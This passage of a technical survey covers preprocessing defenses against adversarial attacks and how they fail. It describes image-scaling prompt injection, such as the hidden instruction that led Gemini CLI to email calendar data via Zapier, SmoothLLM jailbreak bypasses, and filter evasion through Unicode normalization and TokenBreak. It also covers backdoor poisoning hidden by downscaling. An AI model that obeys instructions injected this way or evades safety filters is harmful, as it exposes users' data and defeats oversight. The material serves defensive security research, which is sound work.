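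They then built their own random defense, using only transformations with exact gradients and automatically tuning their strengths for robustness. A standard EOT attack left its accuracy on Imagenette at 71%, but an improved attack reduced it to 6%. The standard attack was weak mainly because its gradient varied too much between random draws. The improved attack keeps a steadier direction by averaging the model's outputs over the draws before computing the loss, instead of averaging the losses, and by carrying momentum from earlier steps.

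The improved attack made less difference on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy from 34% to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training did better on both datasets, keeping accuracy at 37% on Imagenette and 45% on CIFAR-10.

The random defense kept 85% accuracy on Imagenette against AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used to test DiffPure. AutoAttack usually stops as soon as the classifier makes one mistake, but a random defense may make that mistake because of one chance draw. Complicated defenses are easy to overrate in this way, even when their designers try to adapt the attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 published defenses whose designers had attempted adaptive tests.

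### Why training the model removes the protection

A classifier makes many mistakes on heavily transformed images unless the defender trains it on them. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argued that this training also removes the protection. Suppose training succeeds perfectly, so that the classifier F gives the same answer with and without any random transformation t:

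F(t(x)) = F(x), for every image x and every draw t

The equation also holds for an attacked image x′, so the attack works just as well with the transformation as without it.

Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case in which the input is a single number. Half of the inputs belong to class +1 and half to class −1. Each class follows a normal distribution with a mean equal to its label and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier outputs the sign of the number. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate.

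If the attacker can shift the input by ε, the share of correct answers that survive the attack is

- Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) without the defense
- Φ((1 − ε)/s) / Φ(1/s) with the defense and retraining, where s = √(1 + σ²)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the results for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
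|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which rises when the defender adds the random shift and falls again as retraining and voting restore accuracy. The last column, the product of the other two, gives accuracy under attack, which the random shift lowers from 69.1% to 60.9%. A larger share of correct answers survives the attack only because the defense has already caused mistakes on many inputs that the attacker could have changed.

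Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images. They tested combinations of up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette and took a vote over 500 draws. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised its accuracy on clean images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

They also found that many older defenses were not random enough to require EOT. Against the transformations tested by Guo and colleagues, the original EOT attack used 30,000 gradient computations and always succeeded, while an ordinary attack with 1,000 succeeded 99.0% of the time. Against random resizing and padding, 200 computations were enough for 100% success. The transformation is redrawn at every step of an ordinary attack, so many small steps already average over the randomness.

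Randomness helps more against an attacker who can make only a few queries and doesn't know the transformations. Each answer then gives the attacker only noisy information, and a few queries aren't enough to average out the noise.

### Giving the attacker another try

An attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new random draw each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A defense that blocks each independent try with probability 0.9 lets an attacker with 20 tries through with probability

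1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The attacker doesn't have to improve the image between tries, or know anything about the model except whether the last try worked.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise patterns for every image. As the attacker got more tries, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one on CIFAR-10, even when each vote used 100 copies.

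Fixing the noise makes it pointless to resend the same image, but the attacker can still send 20 different ones. Fixed noise might also help a white-box attacker, who can then optimize against it exactly. For randomized smoothing, Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the noise had almost no such disadvantage once each vote used about five noisy copies of the image.

The diffusion purifier DiffPure did lose accuracy under attack, from 88% with new noise each time to 67% with one fixed noise pattern. It reached 83% when it alternated between two patterns and matched the original with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing noise, not from randomness. However, they used an attack from AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim later found to be weak against DiffPure, so a better attack may also eliminate much of the remaining 67%.

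### Hiding the transformation

Many attackers can't see which transformations a company applies. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured how much this affects an attacker who sees only the classifier's final label. Such an attacker queries the classifier with many slightly different images to find where the label changes. An unknown transformation wastes queries because it makes many of the images identical.

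For example, a common way to shrink an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side keeps only one pixel in every 21. An attacker who doesn't know this puts most of the perturbation on pixels that the classifier never receives. With that knowledge, the attacker can perturb the small image directly, then calculate the smallest change to the large image that shrinks to the same result.

The table shows the average size of the change an attacker needed to cause a wrong label, with 5,000 queries per image. The size is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Without preprocessing, the attacker needed a change of 3.6.

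| Transformation | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, averaging neighbors | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Color-depth reduction to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression with a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

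Keeping the transformation secret therefore gave protection, but most of it disappeared once the attacker knew the transformation. The neural compressor was the main exception. With JPEG, the informed attacker needed a smaller change than against the undefended classifier, perhaps because compression already moves some images closer to being misclassified.

These results compare the size of the change at the same number of queries, so they don't directly show how many queries an attacker saves by knowing the transformation. But in tests with up to 50,000 queries against resizing and JPEG, the uninformed attacker never found changes as small as the informed one did.

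Sitawarin and colleagues also showed how an attacker can discover the transformation by guessing and checking. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but get different labels. These images are so close to the boundary between the two labels that almost any change that reaches the classifier can alter their labels.

The attacker then guesses a transformation and alters both images in ways that this transformation would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and neither label changes. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change. Repeating the check makes a wrong guess unlikely to pass by chance.

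They tested the method on models that the company Hugging Face hosts online, with ten models in each test.

| What the attacker has to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing to one of a few common sizes | 49 |
| Any central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |

Knowing which image sizes are common reduced the number of queries needed to identify resizing by about 92%. The attacker has to identify the resizing only once and can then use the answer to attack every later image.

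The method needs a list of candidates that includes the right one, and it works best when the same image always gets the same label. Even when image transformations are random, Gao and colleagues expect that attackers can infer the set of possible transformations unless the defender keeps changing it.

Attackers can also prepare for several likely transformations without identifying the real one. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) found that building preprocessing into the optimization made attacks transfer better across systems with different face detectors, with perturbations of about the same size.

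Many attacks that don't account for the transformation stop as soon as the label changes. This leaves the image barely past the decision boundary, so even a mild transformation can restore the original label. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) uses this to explain why JPEG compression, median smoothing and color-depth reduction stopped one black-box attack on every dataset tested. The same three transformations had little effect on another black-box attack, SimBA.

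### Combining weak defenses

*Feature Squeezing* proposed using several transformations together to detect attacks. The defender runs the classifier on the original image and on each transformed copy, then compares the probabilities it gives to the possible labels. If f(x) is the list of probabilities and T₁, …, T_m are the transformations, the suspicion score is

score(x) = the largest of ‖f(x) − f(T₁(x))‖₁, …, ‖f(x) − f(T_m(x))‖₁

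The double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a classifier gives "toaster" 90% and "dog" 10% for the original image, but "toaster" 20% and "dog" 80% after median smoothing. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The defender sets a threshold that only a small share of clean images exceed, and rejects any image that scores above it. WaveGuard applies the same principle to audio by comparing transcripts from before and after a transformation.

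Different transformations can catch different attacks. If three detectors each missed 20% of attacks independently, all three together would miss only 0.8%.

An adaptive attacker invalidates that calculation by searching for an image that all the detectors miss. As with WaveGuard, the attacker adds up the losses for the original and every transformed copy, and looks for a small change that gives them all the same wrong label. If the model assigns that label a similar probability for each version, the suspicion score stays low.

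*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) tested whether combined defenses are stronger than their parts. It attacked feature squeezing, a group of classifiers trained to specialize in different sets of labels, and a combination of three unrelated detectors. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with only small changes to the images.

Chaining transformations can still make an attack somewhat harder. In *Preprocessors Matter!*, when JPEG compression was the only transformation, an attacker who knew about it could cause a particular wrong label with a 60% smaller change to the image. For a chain of resizing, cropping and the same JPEG compression, the reduction was 46%. An attacker can identify the transformations in a chain one at a time.

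A combination would be more useful if fooling one part made it harder to fool the others. Gao and colleagues suggest splitting a task into independent parts, so that an attacker would have to divide a limited perturbation among them. For example, a system could recognize a spoken keyword separately in each of several frequency ranges. Gao and colleagues leave open how to find such a split for most tasks.

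### What randomized smoothing proves

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance, including attacks nobody has invented. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value and asks which label the classifier gives most often. If that label has probability p, which must be more than one half, no change smaller than

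R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the size of a change is its Euclidean distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a slightly more general form in 2019.

The proof depends on how the noisy copies overlap. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and if δ is small, the old and new clouds mostly coincide. The classifier can be any function, but the worst case is one whose mistakes all lie on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the probability of the top label falls only from p to

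Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is about 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224×224 color image, moves each value by only 0.4 of a brightness step. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a distance of about 12.2, far outside the guarantee. On a 32×32 image, which has fewer values, the same radius allows about 3 steps per value.

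The guarantee can be true even though Gao and colleagues broke smoothed classifiers, because it doesn't cover changes as large as the ones they allowed, which were 8 steps per value on large images. They also found that attacks became more effective as training made the classifiers better at handling noise.

The label can also be wrong even when it is guaranteed not to change. In practice, the defender estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. A vote over 100 copies can differ from the ideal result by chance, which is why repeated tries helped the attacker in the experiment by Lucas and colleagues.

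### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. The defender makes N copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs them all through the model. A judge decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority. If most copies fail to jailbreak the model, that answer is a refusal.

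Let α be the probability that altering a single copy breaks the attack. If the copies are independent and N is odd, the defense succeeds with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Voting strengthens whichever side is ahead. With 11 copies, α = 0.7 gives the defense a 92% chance of success, but α = 0.3 gives it only 8%.

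To turn this into a guarantee, SmoothLLM assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. With this assumption, one can calculate α from the length of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 120 characters, 80 of them in the suffix, and the defender changes 12 characters at random in each copy. The table shows how the result depends on k.

| Changed characters needed to break the suffix (k) | Chance that one copy breaks it (α) | Chance that a vote of 11 stops the attack |
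|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.6% | More than 99.9% |
| 8 | 63.6% | 83% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 0.5% |

The assumption about k is reasonable for many optimized suffixes, which depend on exact tokens. But k is a property of the attack, so an attacker can raise it by optimizing a prompt to survive random typos. An ordinary persuasive sentence may have no small k, because models can understand it despite a few misspellings. Randomized smoothing needs no such assumption, because the defender can estimate p from the image, even if an attacker has altered it. SmoothLLM's calculation also requires a judge that recognizes successful jailbreaks.

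Later results show that the assumption can fail. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) adapted a jailbreak to SmoothLLM. In their strongest setting, its success rate on Llama 2 7B stayed at 80% or higher even when SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters.

Semantic smoothing, proposed by Ji and colleagues in 2024, replaces the random typos with rewrites such as paraphrases, summaries and translations, then takes a vote in the same way. The model receives readable text, and α becomes the chance that a rewrite breaks the attack. That chance should be high for a gibberish suffix, but it may be very low for an attack written in natural language. The best adaptive prompt injection against Gemini 2.0 still worked after paraphrasing 95.2% of the time. That test involved a different kind of attack and no vote,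 but if a jailbreak still worked after each rewrite equally often and independently, a vote over 11 rewrites would stop it less than once in 100,000 attempts.

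## Can the transformation itself be attacked?

Yes, an attacker can design an input that looks harmless until preprocessing changes it. In August 2025, security researchers used such an image to make Google's Gemini command-line tool email a user's calendar data. The image looked harmless at full size but showed an instruction once software shrank it. Scaling methods that average every pixel prevent the usual form of this attack, but they don't stop newer images whose hidden text survives averaging. Text filters have a similar weakness if they check one version of a text and the model receives another.

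### View mismatch

These attacks exploit a view mismatch, a difference between what a person or safety filter inspects and what the model receives after preprocessing. Suppose a person approves an image, and software then applies a transformation T before the model reads it. Starting from a harmless image x, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that meets two conditions:

- x′ still looks like x.
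- T(x′) shows what the attacker wants the model to see.

A canonicalizer should make clean and attacked inputs more alike, so that T(x′) ≈ T(x). Here the attacker uses T to do the opposite, turning a difference that people overlook into a large one in the model's input. The model itself may be working correctly, because if the transformed image clearly shows a wolf, "wolf" is the correct label for it.

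In an image-scaling attack, the transformation T is the step that shrinks a picture to the size a model expects. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the output size, but nothing about the model. Software libraries offer only a few scaling methods, and Sitawarin and colleagues' guess-and-check method can identify common settings with few queries.

### How shrinking an image can reveal another one

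Suppose software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height. Nearest-neighbor scaling copies one pixel from each 4×4 block and discards the other 15, so 6.25% of the pixels determine the whole small image. An attacker can replace those pixels with the pixels of a different picture and leave the rest unchanged.

This works because of aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the new pixel grid turns into a false coarse one. For example, a row of white pixels in which every fourth pixel is black looks light gray from a distance. If the scaler copies only the black pixels, the small row is solid black.

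Other scaling methods combine several pixels. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of the four old pixels closest to each new pixel's position, and bicubic scaling combines the closest 16. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, showed that an attacker's room to hide changes depends on two numbers. Let β be the factor by which each side of the image shrinks, and let σ be the width, in old pixels, of the area that the scaler uses for each new pixel. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share r of pixels that affect the result is at most

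r ≤ (σ/β)²

In the widely used libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow, σ is 1 for nearest-neighbor scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic, however much the image shrinks. The table shows the resulting limits.

| Each side shrinks by a factor of | Nearest-neighbor | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.25% |

An attacker can therefore make any of these methods ignore most of the image by submitting a larger one.

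When bicubic scaling shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 4, it uses every pixel but weights them very unequally. If a new pixel falls midway between old ones, a common version gives each of the four central pixels of each 4×4 block a weight of about 0.32, and each of the other 12 a weight between −0.04 and 0.004. An attacker can concentrate changes on the central pixels, although these changes are easier to see than with nearest-neighbor scaling.

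Some image sizes make the attack easier. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbor scaling when the factor is an odd whole number. With a factor of 5, for example, each new pixel's position falls exactly on an old pixel, which gets all the weight.

### The first attacks

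Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced the attack and automated it. If S is the harmless image, W the small image that the attacker wants and Δ the change to S, the attack solves

minimize ‖Δ‖₂², with every pixel of scale(S + Δ) within ε of W

Here ε is a small tolerance. Common scaling methods only take weighted sums of pixels, so standard optimization software can solve this problem without gradients from a neural network.

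In one example, Baidu's image-recognition service labeled an image "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94, although a person looking at it sees a sheep. Xiao and colleagues also fooled services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, even though these companies didn't disclose how they scaled images. Nearly all the default scaling methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks were vulnerable.

Resizing was hard to avoid at the time. All nine popular vision models that Xiao and colleagues examined required a fixed input size. One Nvidia model for self-driving cars took images of 200×66 pixels, a size that none of the company's recommended cameras produced.

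The same method can hide tampering with training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied it to backdoors, in which a model learns to respond to a secret trigger such as a small black square. The trigger appears only after downscaling, so someone reviewing the full-size training images won't see it.

### Scaling methods that resist the attack

The most direct defense is to use a scaling method that takes every pixel into account. Area scaling does this by replacing each block of pixels with its average. Suppose each side of the image shrinks by a factor of 4 and the attacker changes one pixel in a block from white to black. With nearest-neighbor scaling, the output pixel can change by all 255 brightness levels. With area scaling, it changes by only 16, so the attacker has to blacken every pixel in a white region to turn it black in the output.

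The image library Pillow also offers some protection, because its bilinear and bicubic methods use a wider area when the image shrinks more. Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people attacked images. People missed most of the hidden pictures in attacks on OpenCV or TensorFlow when each side shrank by more than a factor of 5, but they always noticed the hidden picture in attacks on Pillow's bilinear or bicubic scaling.

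Area scaling also held up against adaptive attacks. Quiring and colleagues designed one attack that slightly changed every pixel in a block and another that changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the intended small image but left visible traces of it in the large one. The second attack typically had to change about half of the pixels. The traces were visible even when the attacker could choose a harmless image that already resembled the target.

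For systems that have to keep a vulnerable scaler, Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the pixels it will use. A median filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of its neighbors, and a random filter replaces it with a randomly chosen neighbor. Both filters stopped every static attack, and adaptive attacks again left visible traces. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which smooths an image before shrinking it, eliminated the attack the paper studied.

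These results are unusually good for a defense against adaptive attackers. Quiring and colleagues attribute them to the structure of scaling, which is simple enough to analyze fully, unlike that of a neural network.

However, the tests covered attackers who hide a whole picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, instead hid an adversarial perturbation, which needs much smaller changes. Suppose a median filter is applied to nine pixels with the values 100, 101, and so on up to 108, whose median is 104. An attacker can raise the median to 105 by changing one pixel by one step, but raising it to 200 requires changing five pixels by more than 90 steps each.

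In one experiment, the attacker saw only the classifier's output label and had 20,000 queries per image, with a tight limit on the size of the change, adjusted for image size. Attacking the classifier directly succeeded 53% of the time, while attacking it through a vulnerable scaler succeeded 90% of the time. Adding the median filter, a defense that stops hidden pictures, lowered this only to 67%, so the scaler still helped the attacker.

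The same approach worked on Tencent's online service, where exploiting scaling raised the attack's success rate from 21.8% to 51.7% with 3,000 queries per image.

Gao and colleagues got past four of the five scaling defenses they tested, but not the random filter. Averaged over many draws, this filter gives all nearby pixels equal weight, as area scaling does, so the attacker has no pixels with extra weight to exploit. The classifier remains vulnerable to ordinary adversarial perturbations, which don't depend on the scaler.

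A defender may also want to detect scaling attacks, for example to find tampered images in a training set. Quiring and colleagues looked for the regular pattern that an attack's pixel changes leave in an image's frequencies. Their best detector was 100% accurate on static attacks that hide a whole picture. When an adaptive attacker added misleading frequencies, the detector's accuracy fell to about 50%, and 98% of the attacks still worked.

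A detector that shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original should be harder to evade, because enlarging keeps whatever appeared in the small image, including the hidden picture. But Gao and colleagues found that an earlier detector of this type couldn't distinguish their small perturbations from the normal loss of detail.

### The Gemini calendar attack

By 2025, AI assistants were a more valuable target than classifiers because an assistant can read an instruction in an image and act on it. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Many newer models accept images of different sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads.

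The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a tool for working with Gemini from a command line. Trail of Bits connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps such as email and calendars. The attack had four steps:

1. The user uploads an image that looks harmless at full size.
2. The software shrinks it, and an instruction becomes readable.
3. Gemini follows the instruction and calls Zapier.
4. Zapier sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

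The attack depended on automatic approval. Zapier's default configuration marked its tools as trusted, so Gemini CLI ran them without asking the user. Gemini CLI also showed no preview of the smaller image, so the user had no chance to notice the instruction.

Trail of Bits also got scaling attacks to work on these products:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, with a Gemini model
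- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead of the version the model received, so even a user who checked it carefully would have checked the wrong image.

The researchers first had to identify each product's scaling method, which they did by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. They showed that the attacks can work but didn't report success rates.

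### Remedies

Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling and limiting upload dimensions instead. Users who have to shrink a picture themselves can at least see the result before sending it.

If a product does transform images, it should show users the version the model will receive, even in command-line tools. This removes the mismatch between what users see and what the model receives, but it protects only users who look at the preview. When an agent collects hundreds of images from web pages, nobody checks each one.

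Trail of Bits considers limits on the model's actions the strongest protection. Text in an image should not trigger a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. With this safeguard in the calendar attack, Gemini would still have read the instruction, but the user could have refused to send the data. Confirmation also helps against instructions that are plainly visible in an image.

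They advise against relying on the least vulnerable scaling method, because attacks aren't limited to the three methods their tool targets. Quiring and colleagues instead recommend area scaling. They have strong evidence that it stops attacks that use aliasing to hide pictures, but later work found another way to hide text.

### Hidden text that survives averaging

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to blend letter shapes into busy scenes such as woven fabric or dense leaves. The fine texture distracts from the letters at full size, but shrinking the image removes the texture and leaves the letters.

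This attack can work without aliasing because the letters are part of the image's coarse shading, which a good scaler is supposed to preserve. Averaging every pixel can therefore reveal them.

Zhao and colleagues made 300 such images at 512×512 pixels. They counted an attack as successful if a model reported the hidden text after the image was shrunk but not at full size. Averaged over GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded on 58.75% of the images at 64×64 pixels. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128×128 and 5.60% at 336×336, so the attack mainly threatens systems that shrink images severely. The test measured only what models reported, so some people may be able to read the text at full size.

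An agent that read a hidden instruction often didn't follow it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction 67.67% of the time but took a related action only 4% of the time. With images from a simpler method, it took a related action 2.33% of the time.

They also tested defenses on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with and without each one.

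| Defense | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|
| Area scaling | 68% | 67% |
| Median filter | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75, then area scaling | 68% | 69% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 67% |
| Random masking, with a vote over five copies | 68% | 68% |
| ScaleGuard, static attack | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard, adaptive attack | 42.5% | 15.0% |

ScaleGuard, their own defense, compares the text that a model finds in the full-size image with the text it finds in nine smaller versions, made with three scaling methods at three sizes each. It rejects the image if the same text appears across the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. It therefore checks for a mismatch between the views rather than for one particular way of creating it.

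ScaleGuard rejected 40% of the static attack images but only 27.5% of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attack still had a lower final success rate because it succeeded less often even without a defense. The attacker had only one round of training, based on eight images that had evaded the detector, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. With a stricter judge that required an exact match, static attacks succeeded only 15.7% of the time without a defense and 5.7% with ScaleGuard. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare in practice.

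In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted each image according to the model's answers. Their results section reports success rates of 87% and 91% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the abstract gives 84.5%. They tested only 20 images on one model, and they counted unintended classifications as successes as well as hidden instructions. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how reliably such an attack could make an assistant follow a particular command.

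### Filtering before normalizing

Text preprocessing creates the same problem when a safety filter runs before normalization. Suppose a filter blocks messages that contain the word "delete", and the system then applies the Unicode normalization form NFKC. An attacker writes the word in full-width letters. The filter finds no match, NFKC converts the letters to ordinary ones, and the model reads "delete". Software that checks a file path before resolving it has the same flaw.

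```
Unsafe order:
    if filter(text) approves:
        answer = model(normalize(text))

Safer order:
    clean = normalize(text)
    if filter(clean) approves:
        answer = model(clean)
```

In the unsafe order, normalization helps the attacker because the model might have had more trouble understanding the original full-width letters.

Normalizing text before filtering it is the safer order, but it works only if nothing changes the text after the filter. A pipeline might normalize a message, filter it and then decode parts written in Base64, which would create new text that the filter has not checked. Optical character recognition and paraphrasing create the same problem if they run after the filter, and an attacker may be able to steer the paraphraser's output.

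Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has classified it again. His broader reason is that many systems assume an earlier component's output is safe because it came from inside the system. He had not yet tested the full defense he proposes, but the full-width example shows why transformed text should be checked again.

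A defender can also check both the raw and the normalized text and block a message if either fails. The model will read the normalized text, but the raw text may show signs of an attack that normalization would erase, such as hundreds of invisible characters in a short message. A defender may want to know that someone sent those characters even if they can no longer affect the model.

Checking both the raw and normalized text can add false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, the two together block between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Ordinary text in some languages also contains invisible characters or mixed alphabets. A sensible compromise is to rely on the normalized check to detect forbidden requests and use the raw check mainly to flag suspicious formatting.

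Checking the raw input doesn't replace checking the normalized input, because an attacker can disguise a request in ways that are new to the filter. Neither check helps much if the filter receives the right characters but interprets them differently from the model.

### Filters and models with different tokenizers

A safety filter is often a small classifier with its own tokenizer. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) showed in *The TokenBreak Attack* that this separate tokenizer can create a view mismatch even when the filter and the model receive the same text. The attacker adds letters to certain words so that the filter misclassifies the message but the larger model still interprets it correctly.

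Suppose a spam filter has learned to associate the word "prize" with spam, and an attacker writes "uprize" instead. A WordPiece tokenizer reads from left to right and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary at each step. It might split the word into "up" and "rize", so the filter never receives the token "prize". A Unigram tokenizer picks the most probable split of the whole word. Since "prize" is a common token and "rize" a rare one, it might choose "u" and "prize", which keeps the token the filter associates with spam.

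According to Security Boulevard's *Novel TokenBreak Attack Method Can Bypass LLM Security Features* (2025), Evans and colleagues tested the TokenBreak attack on publicly available filters for prompt injection, toxic language and spam. The attack worked on many of them, but not all. They found that filters with WordPiece or byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizers were vulnerable, while those with Unigram tokenizers were not.

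TokenBreak adds letters to the text itself, so it works through an ordinary text box. The attack by Geh and colleagues requires control over individual tokens, which people who test real applications usually lack, according to SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025). Restoring the standard tokens doesn't stop TokenBreak, because the filter already uses its standard tokens. Unicode normalization doesn't stop it either, because the added letters are ordinary ones.

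The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers suggest choosing filters with Unigram tokenizers and training filters on examples of such tricks. Switching tokenizers is a simple fix for the misspellings they tested, but an attacker could search for others that mislead a Unigram filter. Even if the filter and the model shared a tokenizer, they might still disagree, because a large model can often understand an unusual split that confuses a small one.

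Larger filters can also be sensitive to token boundaries. *Emoji Attack* (2024) tested open models, including Llama Guard, that judge whether another model's answer is harmful. Adding a space or another character inside words was enough to mislead them. In a system that relies on such a judge, a harmful answer could reach a user who can still read it easily.

### False tones in audio

Audio can alias in the same way as images if software lowers the sampling rate without filtering the sound first. At a rate of 8 kHz, for example, a 6 kHz tone then appears at 2 kHz:

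8 kHz − 6 kHz = 2 kHz

If both tones start at their peak, the first four samples of each are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so no later step can determine which tone was in the original.

Suppose an audio file sampled at 48 kHz contains a 19 kHz tone, which many adults can't hear. If software reduces the sampling rate to 16 kHz by keeping every third sample, the tone appears at 3 kHz, well within the range of speech. In principle, an attacker could move a whole spoken command in this way, so that a person hears little or nothing but the model receives speech.

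Common audio resamplers include a low-pass filter that prevents this, so the attack would mainly threaten developers who write their own shortcut or turn the filter off. Image software, by contrast, often used vulnerable scaling methods by default.

Researchers have suggested that such attacks on AI models are possible, but there is much less evidence for audio than for images. Trail of Bits left voice AI to future work in its post on image scaling. The abstract of a later talk, listed as Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), includes audio transformations among the steps attackers might exploit but reports no results for them.

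Xiao and colleagues compare their image attack to DolphinAttack, which successfully sent commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Google Now on ultrasound that people couldn't hear. DolphinAttack relied on distortion in the microphone's circuits rather than on careless resampling. The distortion shifts part of the ultrasound down to ordinary speech frequencies before the software receives the recording, so a low-pass filter in software would come too late to stop the attack.

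### Flaws in the software

Scaling attacks work even when the software does what its developers intended. Programming errors are a separate risk. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which flaws in a system's code, including ones that let an attacker take control of a running program, could also cause recognition errors.

A canonicalization step has to open untrusted files before anything has checked their content. Decoders for formats such as JPEG and MP3 are complicated, so adding them to a pipeline gives an attacker more code to target. Keeping the decoders up to date and running them in an isolated process with few permissions limits the damage from any flaws.

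## What do these defenses cost in capability?

Most of these transformations reduce performance only slightly when a task depends on just the gist of an input, such as summarizing an email or captioning a photograph. They do more damage when exact form matters, as in computer code, small print or languages that a tokenizer handles badly. For example, paraphrasing emails caused no detectable loss in the quality of Gemini 1.5's summaries, while randomly splitting words lowered another model's score across 27 languages by about 24%. JPEG compression adds negligible computation, but a vote over paraphrases can take more than 20 model calls per request.

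### Measuring the loss

The utility cost of a transformation T is the average drop in a model's score on clean inputs:

utility cost = average of [score(f(x)) − score(f(T(x)))] over clean inputs x

Researchers report this drop either in points or as a share of the original score. A fall from 54 to 48 is 6 points, or 11%.

A defense can reduce capability only slightly on average but greatly for a few users. If a paraphraser ruins 5 of 100 requests and leaves the others unharmed, the average loss is only 5%, but all five may come from programmers.

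### Paraphrasing ordinary requests

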